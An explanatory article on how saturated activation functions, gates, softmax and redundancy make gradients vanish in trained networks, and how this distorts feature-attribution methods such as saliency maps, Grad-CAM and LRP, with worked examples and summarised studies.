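# Saturated activation functions and vanishing gradients in the analysis of trained neural networks

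## Backpropagation as a tool for studying a trained network

A neural network is a function built from many simple units. Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes gradients, the rates at which the network's output changes as each number inside it changes. Engineers use gradients to train networks. Researchers also use them in trained networks to find out which parts of an input, or which internal units, matter for a given output. This method is known to be unreliable when a unit is saturated, meaning that its response has levelled off and its slope is close to zero. Backpropagation multiplies by that slope, so the gradient almost disappears as it passes through the unit, even if the unit determined the output. A gradient that has shrunk too far to be informative is called a vanishing gradient.

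Gradient-based analysis is common outside machine learning research. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) covers about 409 brain-imaging studies from 2017 to 2025 that applied explanation methods to deep networks, and backpropagation methods are one of the main families in its classification.

### Layers, units and scores

A standard network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers coming from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The resulting number is the unit's pre-activation, z. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to z, the activation function, and the output of that function is the unit's activation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a whole network of m layers as one nested formula:

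f(x) = Wₘ φ(Wₘ₋₁ φ(… φ(W₁x + b₁) …) + bₘ₋₁) + bₘ

In this formula, x is the input, each W contains a layer's weights, each b contains its biases, and φ is the activation function. Without φ, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The sigmoid maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it to the range from −1 to 1. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU and is common in language models.

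The last layer in the formula has no activation function. Its outputs are raw scores called logits, one for each class an image might belong to or, in a language model, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. Analysts often take the gradient of the logit rather than the probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits to generate images representing a class, explaining that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. They also tried using probabilities, which produced worse images.

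### The chain rule, run backwards

Backpropagation is the chain rule of calculus, applied many times. If y depends on u, and u depends on x, then the rate at which y changes with x is the product of the two separate rates:

dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx

An example adapted from the slides of Stanford CS231n, a course on neural networks, illustrates the procedure with (a + b) · c, where a = −2, b = 5 and c = −4. The forward pass computes the sum, 3, and then the product, −12, and stores both. The backward pass starts at the output with a gradient of 1. At the multiplication, the rate of change with respect to the sum is the other factor, −4. At the addition, the local rates are both 1, so a and b each have a gradient of −4. As a check, raising a by 0.01 moves the result from −12 to −12.04.

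Backpropagation multiplies the gradient arriving at a unit by the local derivative f′(z), which is the slope of the activation function at the unit's current pre-activation z. It then multiplies the result by the weight of each incoming connection and passes it to the unit below, where the gradients from all the units above are added together. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) expresses the outcome as a sum over paths. For two units in neighbouring layers, the gradient is w · f′(z). For units further apart, the weights and local derivatives along each path between them are multiplied together, and the products for all the paths are added.

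Backpropagation reuses intermediate results instead of listing every path, so it needs time proportional to the number of connections. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network, as *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) points out. The chain rule becomes a product of numbers, as the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) puts it, so backpropagation never derives a general formula for the gradient. Those numbers come from the forward pass just completed, which makes the gradient specific to one input. A different image changes the pre-activations and therefore the local derivatives, so a unit that blocked the gradient before may now let it through.

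### Training gradients and analysis gradients

In training, the backward pass starts from the loss, a measure of the network's error on training examples. Training uses the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights and biases, because those are the values it adjusts. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) presents backpropagation as an efficient way to compute these gradients.

To analyze a trained network, the analyst keeps the weights fixed, picks an output (usually a logit), and computes its gradient with respect to the input features or to values inside the network. The software documentation *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) also distinguishes this use of gradients from training, and notes that these methods are fast and simple because they reuse the gradient routines that deep learning libraries already contain for training.

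Small local derivatives shrink the gradients used in both training and analysis. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so ten sigmoid layers multiply a gradient by at most 0.25¹⁰, roughly one millionth, ignoring the weights. The course chapter *Activation Functions and the Vanishing Gradient* explains that the early layers then hardly learn. An engineer will notice this during training, but an analyst can more easily miss the problem, because a small gradient looks exactly like evidence that the feature does not matter. Successful training does not rule the problem out, since gradients can come close to zero for a function that fits its data well, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes.

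Several widely used analyses depend on this computation:

- A saliency map scores each input feature, such as a pixel, by the gradient of the output with respect to it, often ignoring the sign.
- Gradient times input, proposed in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), multiplies that gradient by the feature's own value, which gives a linear estimate of the feature's effect compared with a value of zero.
- Grad-CAM, from the 2016 paper of that name, averages a class score's gradient over each channel of an image network's last convolutional layer and uses the averages to weight the channels in a coarse heat map.
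- Activation maximisation, which Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe in detail, follows the gradient uphill and adjusts the input itself until a chosen unit or class responds as strongly as possible.
- Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate how the output would change if an internal value took the value it has on another input.

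Backpropagation is attractive for studying a trained network because it requires little computation. Simonyan and colleagues needed one backward pass for a saliency map. One can measure a pixel's importance directly by blanking it out and running the network again, but that takes a run per pixel or patch, and Ancona and colleagues cite methods of this type that need hours for one image.

The saving is larger still for internal components. The direct measurement there is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces a component's value with its value from another run and observes the output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each would need a forward pass of its own. Attribution patching multiplies the difference between the two values by the gradient at the original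 value:

estimated effect = (value on the other prompt − value on this prompt) × gradient

Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching each component in a network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe it as a standard first step in locating the parts of a language model behind a behaviour. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied it to models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. For one of them, π0.5, the paper found no significant correlation between its results and those of activation patching. Saturation may not be the cause, since any strong curvature in a network can make a linear estimate inaccurate.

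### Saturation in numbers

An activation function is saturated at an input where it is nearly flat, meaning its derivative is close to zero. The derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid σ can be computed from their outputs alone. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), and that of the sigmoid is σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), so both are small when the output is near one of its limits.

| Pre-activation z | tanh(z) | Slope of tanh | σ(z) | Slope of σ |
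|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

Both functions are symmetrical, so their slopes at −3 and −5 are the same as at 3 and 5. They saturate gradually, with no definite starting point. At z = 3, tanh has 1% of its maximum slope left and the sigmoid has 18%. Other activation functions flatten in different ways. ReLU, for example, has a slope of exactly zero for every negative pre-activation.

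"Saturation" has a second meaning in the literature. *Spectral Analysis of Latent Representations* (Shenk, Richter and colleagues, 2019) defines "layer saturation" as the proportion of eigenvalues needed to explain 99% of the variance in a layer's activations. *Exploring the Properties and Evolution of Neural Network Eigenspaces during Training* (2021) describes it more plainly as how many of the layer's available dimensions matter for its task. This quantity measures how much of a layer's space the data fill and does not involve slopes.

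### A chain of three units

An example network has three tanh units in a row and no biases. The input is x = 1, and the weights into the units are 1, 4 and 1.

| Unit | Incoming weight | Pre-activation | Activation | Local derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.00 | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| Second | 4 | 3.05 | 0.995 | 0.009 |
| Third | 1 | 0.995 | 0.760 | 0.423 |

The backward pass starts with a gradient of 1 at the output. The third unit multiplies it by 0.423, and the second unit multiplies the result by 0.009, which leaves 0.0038. The weight of 4 raises this to 0.0152, and the first unit's factor of 0.42 reduces it to 0.0064, which is the gradient of the output with respect to x. Almost all of the reduction happens in the second unit. The other two units could not have offset it because the slope of tanh is never greater than 1, so only weights can enlarge the gradient during the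 backward pass.

Lowering the middle weight from 4 to 1 reduces the output from 0.76 to 0.57, as expected from a weaker connection. However, the gradient rises to 0.168, about 26 times its former value. Judged by the gradient, x became far more important when its influence on the output was cut. This happens because the larger weight had pushed the middle unit into the flat part of its curve, where small changes in input barely affect its output.

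### Local sensitivity and contribution

The gradient of 0.0064 correctly describes the effect of a small change in x. If x goes from 1 to 1.1, the output of the original chain rises by about 0.0005, close to the gradient's estimate of 0.0006. But if x goes from 1 to 0, the output drops from 0.76 to 0, so the entire output came from x.

A gradient measures local sensitivity, the effect of a small change from the network's current state. People looking for an explanation often want the contribution, meaning how much of the output is due to a feature having the value it had. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis shows what would make the picture more or less of a car, but the more basic question is what makes it a car.

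An output's sensitivity to an input can differ from that input's contribution, even in a model with no flat regions. Ancona and colleagues imagine a forecast of total capital equal to 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the total and the second only $10,000. Sensitivity is the right measure for someone deciding what to change, including an attacker looking for the smallest alteration that fools a classifier, but the wrong one for explaining where the capital came from.

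In the investment example, multiplying each gradient by its input gives the exact contribution, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. In the three-unit chain, the same multiplication gives 0.0064 against a true difference of 0.76, because the slope at x = 1 is a poor guide to the slopes between 0 and 1. At x = 0 all three local derivatives equal 1 and the gradient is 4; by x = 1 the gradient has fallen more than 600-fold. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states the general result that a feature can change a prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero wherever the function is locally flat.

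Contribution, unlike sensitivity, also depends on a baseline, which is a reference input to compare with the actual input. The investment example and the chain both use zero as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average of the data and a blurred copy of the image. A different baseline can give a different contribution for the same prediction, so a feature's contribution is defined only relative to a baseline.

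The terms for this distinction are inconsistent. *The elephant in the interpretability room* uses "saliency" only for contribution and calls the plain gradient "sensitivity", but "saliency map" originally meant a map of plain gradients. "Sensitivity" and "contribution" are the less ambiguous terms.

A small gradient alone does not show which case an analyst is looking at. If the same three tanh units have weights 0.0064, 1 and 1, the gradient at x = 1 is again 0.0064, but the output is also only 0.0064, so setting x to zero would lower it by just that amount. The two chains have the same gradient at x = 1, but x contributes more than a hundred times as much to the output in the earlier chain as in this one.

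## Where gradients vanish inside a trained network, and why

In the three-unit chain, a single tanh unit on the flat part of its curve hid the contribution of x. Large networks now rarely use tanh between layers, but the functions that replaced it also have flat regions, as do softmax and gates, which scale a signal up or down. A network's output can also be flat around an input even when none of its units is on a flat part of its curve.

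### Activation functions

The sigmoid and tanh flatten at both ends. Far from zero, each further step of 1 in the pre-activation divides the sigmoid's slope by about 2.7 and tanh's by about 7.4. The sigmoid's slope is equally small at both ends, but the unit passes almost nothing to the next layer when its output is near 0 and almost its maximum when its output is near 1. If the unit's contribution is measured against a baseline output of zero, a vanished gradient therefore misses more of that contribution at the upper end.

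ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative pre-activations and 1 for positive ones. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2026) uses this to save memory during training. For each ReLU unit, it stores one bit recording whether the pre-activation was positive, which is all the backward pass through the function needs. The paper also counts the zeros in two language models that use ReLU², the square of ReLU, whose slope is 2z for positive z and 0 otherwise. In the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, an average of 92.7% of the activations in the feed-forward layers were zero. No gradient passes through those units, so a gradient analysis at a given token covers only about 7% of the feed-forward units.

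A zero gradient is often correct for a unit that outputs zero, since the unit adds nothing to the next layer. But an input feature can matter by switching a unit off. If the unit has a negative weight on the network's output, switching it off raises that output, and the gradient does not reflect this effect. Dead units output zero for every input, so they never affect the network's output and their zero gradients are not misleading. The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) lists dead units as a known weakness of ReLU, and *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that a large fraction of units in a language model have incoming weights close to zero.

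GELU is z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU, a similar smooth function, is z · σ(z). By the product rule, with φ as the normal density, their slopes are:

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + z · φ(z)

SiLU′(z) = σ(z) + z · σ(z) · (1 − σ(z))

| Pre-activation z | Slope of ReLU | Slope of GELU | Slope of SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | almost 0 | −0.012 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.012 | −0.088 |
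| −2 | 0 | −0.085 | −0.091 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.083 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.93 |

For negative pre-activations z, GELU and SiLU have slopes that are small but rarely zero, and SiLU flattens at more negative z than GELU. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that both functions dip below zero and return towards it as z falls, so each has a minimum. The slope is zero at the minimum, where the output is about −0.17 for GELU (at z ≈ −0.75) and −0.28 for SiLU (at z ≈ −1.28). To the left of the minimum, the slope is negative, so raising z lowers the output.

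Language models use the shallow negative region of GELU and SiLU. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), clamping only the negative pre-activations of a small group of neurons damaged a model's grammar far more than doing the same to randomly chosen neurons. An analyst who treats this region as "off" will miss that computation.

### Gates

A gate multiplies a signal by a number that the network computes from the same input. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Shift-and-Balance Attention*, derive the gradient for Squeeze-and-Excite, a component of image networks in which one sigmoid scales a whole channel. Let T be the channel's signal, z the gate's pre-activation and s = σ(z). The output is y = s · T, and the product rule gives:

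dy/dx = s(1 − s) · T · dz/dx + s · dT/dx

The term with dz/dx is the influence of x on the gate, and the term with dT/dx is its influence on the signal. When the gate is nearly shut, at s = 0.01, both terms shrink about a hundredfold. When it is wide open, at s = 0.99, the signal's gradient passes almost intact, but the gate's gradient is still multiplied by only 0.0099. The output is then attributed almost entirely to whatever the channel carried, and hardly at all to whatever opened the gate.

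Sigmoid gates are also used in some language models. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed them after the attention step in a model with 15 billion parameters. The trained gates had an average value of 0.116, and most values were close to zero. With that average, the mean of the sigmoid's derivative, s(1 − s), cannot exceed 0.103, while the derivative's maximum is 0.25. Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate that could not fall below 0.5. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5.90 with this gate, 5.76 with the ordinary gate and 6.03 with no gate. The nearly closed gates evidently helped the model and were not a failure of training.

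*Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated layer in language models and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. SwiGLU computes u · SiLU(g), where u and g are two weighted sums of the same input. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient through u by SiLU(g) and the gradient through g by u · SiLU′(g). For strongly negative g, both factors are close to zero. For large positive g, SiLU stays steep, so it does not saturate there. The gradient through g is also close to zero whenever u is close to zero, however steep SiLU is. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) finds that activations at or near zero are common across current models of this type.

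### Softmax over classes and over tokens

The slope of a softmax probability p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), and with respect to another score zⱼ it is −p · pⱼ. All these slopes approach zero as one probability approaches 1. The slope with respect to its own score is about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, define the margin m of a class as its score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all other scores. The softmax probability of the class is then exactly the sigmoid σ(m), whose slope is about e⁻ᵐ for large m. Standard software adds e⁻ᵐ to 1. Once the margin passes about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, or 5.5 in the 16-bit format bfloat16, the sum rounds to 1 and the gradient of the loss with respect to the top score becomes exactly zero. For example, with the scores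 9, −9 and −9, common libraries return zero for this gradient, but its true value is about −3 × 10⁻⁸.

Differentiating the logit avoids the softmax over classes but not the one inside attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between tokens. An attention head scores the available tokens, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted average o of their value vectors v. The derivative of o with respect to token k's score is:

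pₖ · (vₖ − o)

The derivative of an attention head's output o with respect to the attention score for token k is near 0 when the attention weight pₖ is near 0. It is also near 0 when pₖ is near 1, because o is then almost equal to the value vector vₖ. The gradient still reaches vₖ, multiplied by pₖ, so the analysis keeps what information the head moved but loses why it attended to that token. Kramár and colleagues trace some of attribution patching's errors to this effect.

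Attention saturates at moderate scores. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) shows that if the top score among T tokens exceeds every other score by at least Δ, the other tokens together receive at most (T − 1)e^(−Δ) of the attention weight. With 1,000 tokens and a lead of 12, that is less than 0.7%. In small transformers, *SSA* (2025) shows that attention collapses onto a single token whenever the input contains unusually large values, whether or not that token is relevant.

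Trained models also routinely concentrate their attention. Without gates, the model of Qiu and colleagues placed an average of 46.7% of its attention on the first token, and 83% in one layer. These averages do not show how many individual heads were saturated. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a clearer example, using a task that requires action only at a trigger token. At every other token, single-layer models put nearly all their attention weight on the first position. The paper also proves that softmax attention cannot reach a low loss on this task without doing so.

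### Redundant evidence

A network's output can be flat because the input contains more evidence than the decision needs. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, illustrate this with a classifier that outputs max(x₁, x₂, x₃). For the input (1, 1, 0), the output is 1. Removing either x₁ or x₂ alone leaves it at 1, although only these two features support the decision.

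A gradient can vanish even when no unit is in a flat region. For example, a network can compute the larger of two numbers as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9, the ReLU is on and has a slope of 1. The input x₂ affects the output directly, with a slope of +1, and through the ReLU, with a slope of −1. These slopes cancel, so the gradient with respect to x₂ is exactly zero, even though x₂ would produce an output of 0.9 if x₁ were 0.

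Gu and Tresp found the same behaviour in five image classifiers. They removed one animal's head, or part of a body, from a photograph of two zebras. AlexNet's probability for "zebra" stayed at 0.9999 each time. DenseNet's fell from 0.9805 to 0.9711 without the head and rose to 0.99 without one of the body parts. Using logits instead of probabilities did not remove the effect in Inception-v3 or ResNet. Redundancy is therefore a harder problem than a flat activation function, because deleting features one at a time, the usual check on a gradient, also fails.

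### Why training leads into flat regions

The usual training loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. For a margin m, this equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which keeps falling as m grows and never reaches zero. Larger scores therefore still reduce the loss after every answer is right. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, observed this in small networks learning arithmetic modulo 113. Once training accuracy reached 100%, the updates mostly scaled up the logits without changing any prediction, until rounding set many of the gradients to zero and learning stopped.

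The loss always favours a larger margin m, though its gradient shrinks as e⁻ᵐ. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, counteracts this growth. Barron and colleagues corrected the rounding error and trained a small transformer on addition modulo 31. With weight decay and a common optimiser setting, the margins levelled off near 18, where the slope of the probability is about 10⁻⁸. On similar tasks without weight decay, the margins kept rising. Networks can memorise such tasks completely, whereas ordinary text usually allows several next words, so training pushes language models less strongly towards margins this large.

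Logits usually grow because the weights grow, and larger weights can also enlarge the pre-activations and attention scores inside the network. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* describes this as a plausible route to saturated attention. But growth in scale cannot explain the zeros of ReLU, since multiplying a pre-activation by a positive number never changes its sign. In a model with 162 million parameters, Zhu and colleagues saw the share of zeros rise from about half to 82% during training, although no part of the training objective encouraged this.

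Confident decisions also affect which features a network learns. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) trained a network with 500 ReLU units on points in a plane. When a slight shift of the points made horizontal position enough to separate the two classes, the network ignored vertical position. The examples it already classified correctly contributed too little gradient for it to learn more from them. This limits how much redundant evidence a network learns to use, though the zebra results suggest that large image classifiers still use plenty.

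### The Inception scaling study

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for saturation in Inception, an accurate 22-layer image classifier with 1,000 classes. The network labelled their first photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay outside the camera. Blacking out the areas to the left of the camera and above it raised the probability to 0.9966, so those pixels had not supported the label.

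They then took thirty random images and multiplied all pixel values by a factor α that ranged from 0 (black) to 1 (the original). For every image, the probability of the top class rose and then flattened, usually by the time α reached about 0.2. It flattened even for images whose final probability was well below 1. The scores before softmax flattened too, so softmax was not the only cause.

Sundararajan and colleagues compared each layer's activations for the dimmed image with those for the original. The differences levelled off in every layer they plotted. In the deepest, which has 50,176 neurons, the cosine distance was below 0.01 once α exceeded 0.6. However, cosine distance compares only the direction of two activation vectors, not their length. Dimming the input to a ReLU network without biases shrinks all its activations in proportion, so the cosine distance would be zero at every brightness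 even though the network was not saturated. The Euclidean distance, which does depend on length, also levelled off, and this is stronger evidence of saturation.

Dimming also tests only one of the 150,528 directions in which a colour image of this size can change. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it natural for the network to tolerate changes in brightness, since its training images presumably included dark ones. A flat curve shows that the pixels' effects add up to almost nothing as the image brightens, but individual pixels can still have sizeable gradients that cancel.

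In a follow-up, *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured logits on 2,500 images. On average, the logit completed 90% of its rise at α = 0.28 in Inception-v3, 0.38 in ResNet-50 and 0.49 in VGG-19. In the flat region that followed, the gradients were smaller than during the rise but stayed well above zero.

Flattening was less uniform outside image classification. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found it only between α = 0.9 and 1. They also scaled the vectors representing ten input words in an LSTM language model, an older design that reads text word by word. Nineteen of twenty curves were flat near full scale.

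They hypothesized that the gradients of important features do not vanish early in training and saturate only after the network has learned those features, when the input lies far from the decision boundary. They did not test this, which would have required measuring the same gradients at several stages of training. Prieto and colleagues observed growing margins, which support the hypothesis for the output scores of small networks. Saturation can also come before learning, as *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) describes in small transformers. Attention concentrated on punctuation-like tokens early in training and blocked the learning signal for the task, and accuracy rose only after that attention had weakened.

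The Inception result is a decade old. The newer figures for language models, such as the share of zero activations in Nemotron-H, describe single components. They show that flat regions are common in current architectures, but they don't measure how often a whole model's output is flat around its input.

### Shattered gradients

A gradient can also be uninformative without being small. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied ReLU networks whose gradients keep a normal size but change erratically from one input to the next. They built networks with a single number as input and 200 units per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise.

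Gradients at different inputs become less correlated with depth because different inputs switch on different ReLU units. A typical input turns on half the units in each layer, and only half of those are also active for a second typical input. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that with standard starting weights, the variance of the gradient stays at 1 at any depth, while the correlation between the gradients at two inputs falls as 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers, and is below 0.001 after ten layers. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline to roughly 1/√L when combined with batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of each layer's values.

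These results hold for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. In a trained network, an analyst can distinguish saturation from shattering by comparing gradients at nearby inputs. Saturation makes them all small, while shattering leaves them normal in size but inconsistent with one another. In the flat stretches that Miglani and colleagues measured, the logit hardly changed, but the gradients remained sizeable and produced noisy attributions, which does not fit the textbook picture of vanishing gradients. Shattering could explain this, though the study did not test for it.

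## What saturation does to feature attribution

A gradient is only a local slope, so saturation leads to a wrong explanation when someone treats the gradient as a feature's contribution. People mostly use attributions to compare features, such as by finding the brightest part of a heat map, so saturation matters in practice when it changes how the features rank.

### From a small gradient to a wrong ranking

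Sarpong and Commey illustrate the problem with a function of one feature, f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. Between the baseline and the input, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, and x is responsible for all of it. The slope at x = 1 is 5 · exp(−5), or 0.034. A saliency map scores the feature by this slope, and gradient times input multiplies the slope by 1, so both scores are about 3% of the true contribution. Other values of x show how the error develops:

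| x | Output, and true contribution of x | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.393 | 3.03 | 0.303 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 1.84 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.41 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.99995 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

Gradient times input estimates a feature's contribution fairly well at x = 0.1. The estimate peaks at x = 0.2 and then falls while the contribution keeps rising, so above x = 0.2, stronger evidence gets a lower attribution score.

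When a model has more than one feature, a saturated feature's low gradient can lead to a wrong ranking. Suppose the output is 1 − exp(−5x₁) + 0.1x₂ and both features equal 1. Then x₁ contributes 0.993 and x₂ contributes 0.1, but their gradients are 0.034 and 0.1. A heat map of the gradients, scaled to its own maximum, would show x₂ at full brightness and x₁ at a third of that brightness, although x₁ contributes ten times as much.

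The ranking changes because only one of the two features passes through the flat part of an activation function. If the whole sum went through a saturated sigmoid instead, both gradients would shrink by the same factor, and the scaled heat map would not change. Saturation therefore distorts attribution most inside a network, where it affects some paths and not others.

### The sensitivity axiom

A strange heat map can come from a bad attribution method or from a network that relies on strange features, and it is hard to tell which by experiment. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) therefore sets out conditions that any attribution method should meet. Under its sensitivity axiom, if an input and a baseline differ in exactly one feature and the network's predictions for them differ, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution.

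Gradients violate the sensitivity axiom, which requires a feature to get nonzero attribution if changing it alone from its baseline value changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the one-unit network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, and x gets no attribution even though it caused the entire change in output.

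The exponential function technically satisfies the sensitivity axiom, because 0.034 is not zero. It fails a stronger condition, completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. When only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature's score must equal the whole change, so completeness implies sensitivity. When several features differ, completeness fixes only the total, so a method can satisfy it and still divide the credit badly.

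Like gradients, methods that use only a small neighbourhood of the input can fail when that neighbourhood lies entirely within the flat region. Sundararajan and colleagues make this point about LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, has the same limit. For the exponential function at x = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average gradient only from 0.034 to 0.038.

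### Where each method loses the signal

During the backward pass that produces a saliency map, the gradient shrinks to almost zero at each saturated unit. The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, so a feature's score comes almost entirely from paths that avoid those units. The map is therefore rarely blank, and a reader can't tell from it that the influence through saturated units is missing.

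Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, which cannot restore a gradient that has already vanished through saturation. Lan and Corces (2022), in *Deep learning approaches for noncoding variant prioritization in neurodegenerative diseases*, describe the consequence for networks that predict gene activity from DNA. If two stretches of DNA can each produce the full output alone, the gradient for both is zero whenever both are present, and the analysis misses the sequences biologists want to find.

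The usual alternative is to change one DNA letter at a time and rerun the network. This takes three runs per letter, or about 393,000 runs for Basenji, one of the reviewed models, which takes 131,000 letters as input. It would also miss both stretches, because they are redundant.

Grad-CAM loses the signal when it computes its channel weights. For class c, let Aᵏ be the activations of channel k in the last convolutional layer:

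weight αₖ = average over all positions of ∂(score of c)/∂Aᵏ

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ)

In Grad-CAM, if the units above a channel are saturated, the channel's weight is near zero and it disappears from the map, even if it responded strongly to the image. Saturated units below the last convolutional layer don't cause this problem, because the backward pass never reaches them. Many image networks have only average pooling and one linear layer above the last convolutional layer, so the gradient of a logit is constant and saturation can't shrink the weights when Grad-CAM is computed from logits. Saturation can shrink the weights in networks such as VGG19, which has further ReLU layers above that point, and in any network when the analyst differentiates a probability.

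Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does not use the slope at all. It starts with the output score, called relevance, and passes it down layer by layer. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units i below it in proportion to what they added to its pre-activation zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢ · aᵢ / (zⱼ ± ε)) · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that this rule is equivalent to gradient times input with f(z)/z in place of the slope f′(z) at every activation function. For tanh at z = 3, the ratio is 0.33 and the slope is 0.01. In the chain of three tanh units, gradient times input gave 0.0064, while LRP gives the correct contribution, 0.76.

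This advantage depends on the activation function. For ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope, so LRP with this rule gives the same result as gradient times input on a network that uses only ReLU. Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with stepping over flat regions, but under this rule LRP, like gradient times input, gives x a score of zero in their ReLU example. For the sigmoid, the ratio can instead be too large. The sigmoid is 0.5 at z = 0, so the ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01, and Ancona and colleagues found that attributions then concentrate on a few features.

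LRP can also lose the signal because it assigns no relevance to a unit with aᵢ = 0, even if large positive and negative inputs cancelled to produce that zero.

### Networks built by hand

With a trained network, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this difficulty by setting the weights of four small LSTMs by hand. An LSTM stores information in a cell state c as it reads a sequence. At each step, gates f and i control how much of the old state to keep and how much of a new value g to add, and a gate o controls the output h:

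c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · g

h(t) = o · tanh(c(t))

The networks solve three tasks perfectly:

- In the counting task, the network decides whether a string has more a's than b's. It adds a fixed amount v to the cell for each a and subtracts v for each b. All symbols should get scores of roughly equal size, with opposite signs for a and b.
- In the subsequence task, it checks whether a string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with other symbols allowed in between. Only symbols that belong to such a pair should get a score. Hao built one network that uses counters and another that simulates an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states.
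- In the bracket task, it predicts the next closing bracket. For "[([]" the answer is ")", and the unclosed "(" should get the largest score.

Hao applied saliency, gradient times input, LRP, occlusion and integrated gradients. Occlusion sets one symbol at a time to zero and reruns the network. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input.

| Method | Counting | Subsequences, counters | Subsequences, automaton | Brackets |
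|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Zero for every symbol | Favours the end of the string | Last symbol only | Zero everywhere |
| Gradient times input | As expected | Mostly as expected | Last symbol only | Zero everywhere |
| Integrated gradients | As expected | Mostly as expected | No clear pattern | Zero everywhere |
| Occlusion | Right signs, lower scores for the rarer symbol | Mostly as expected | Does not match the relevant symbols | Finds the right bracket inconsistently |
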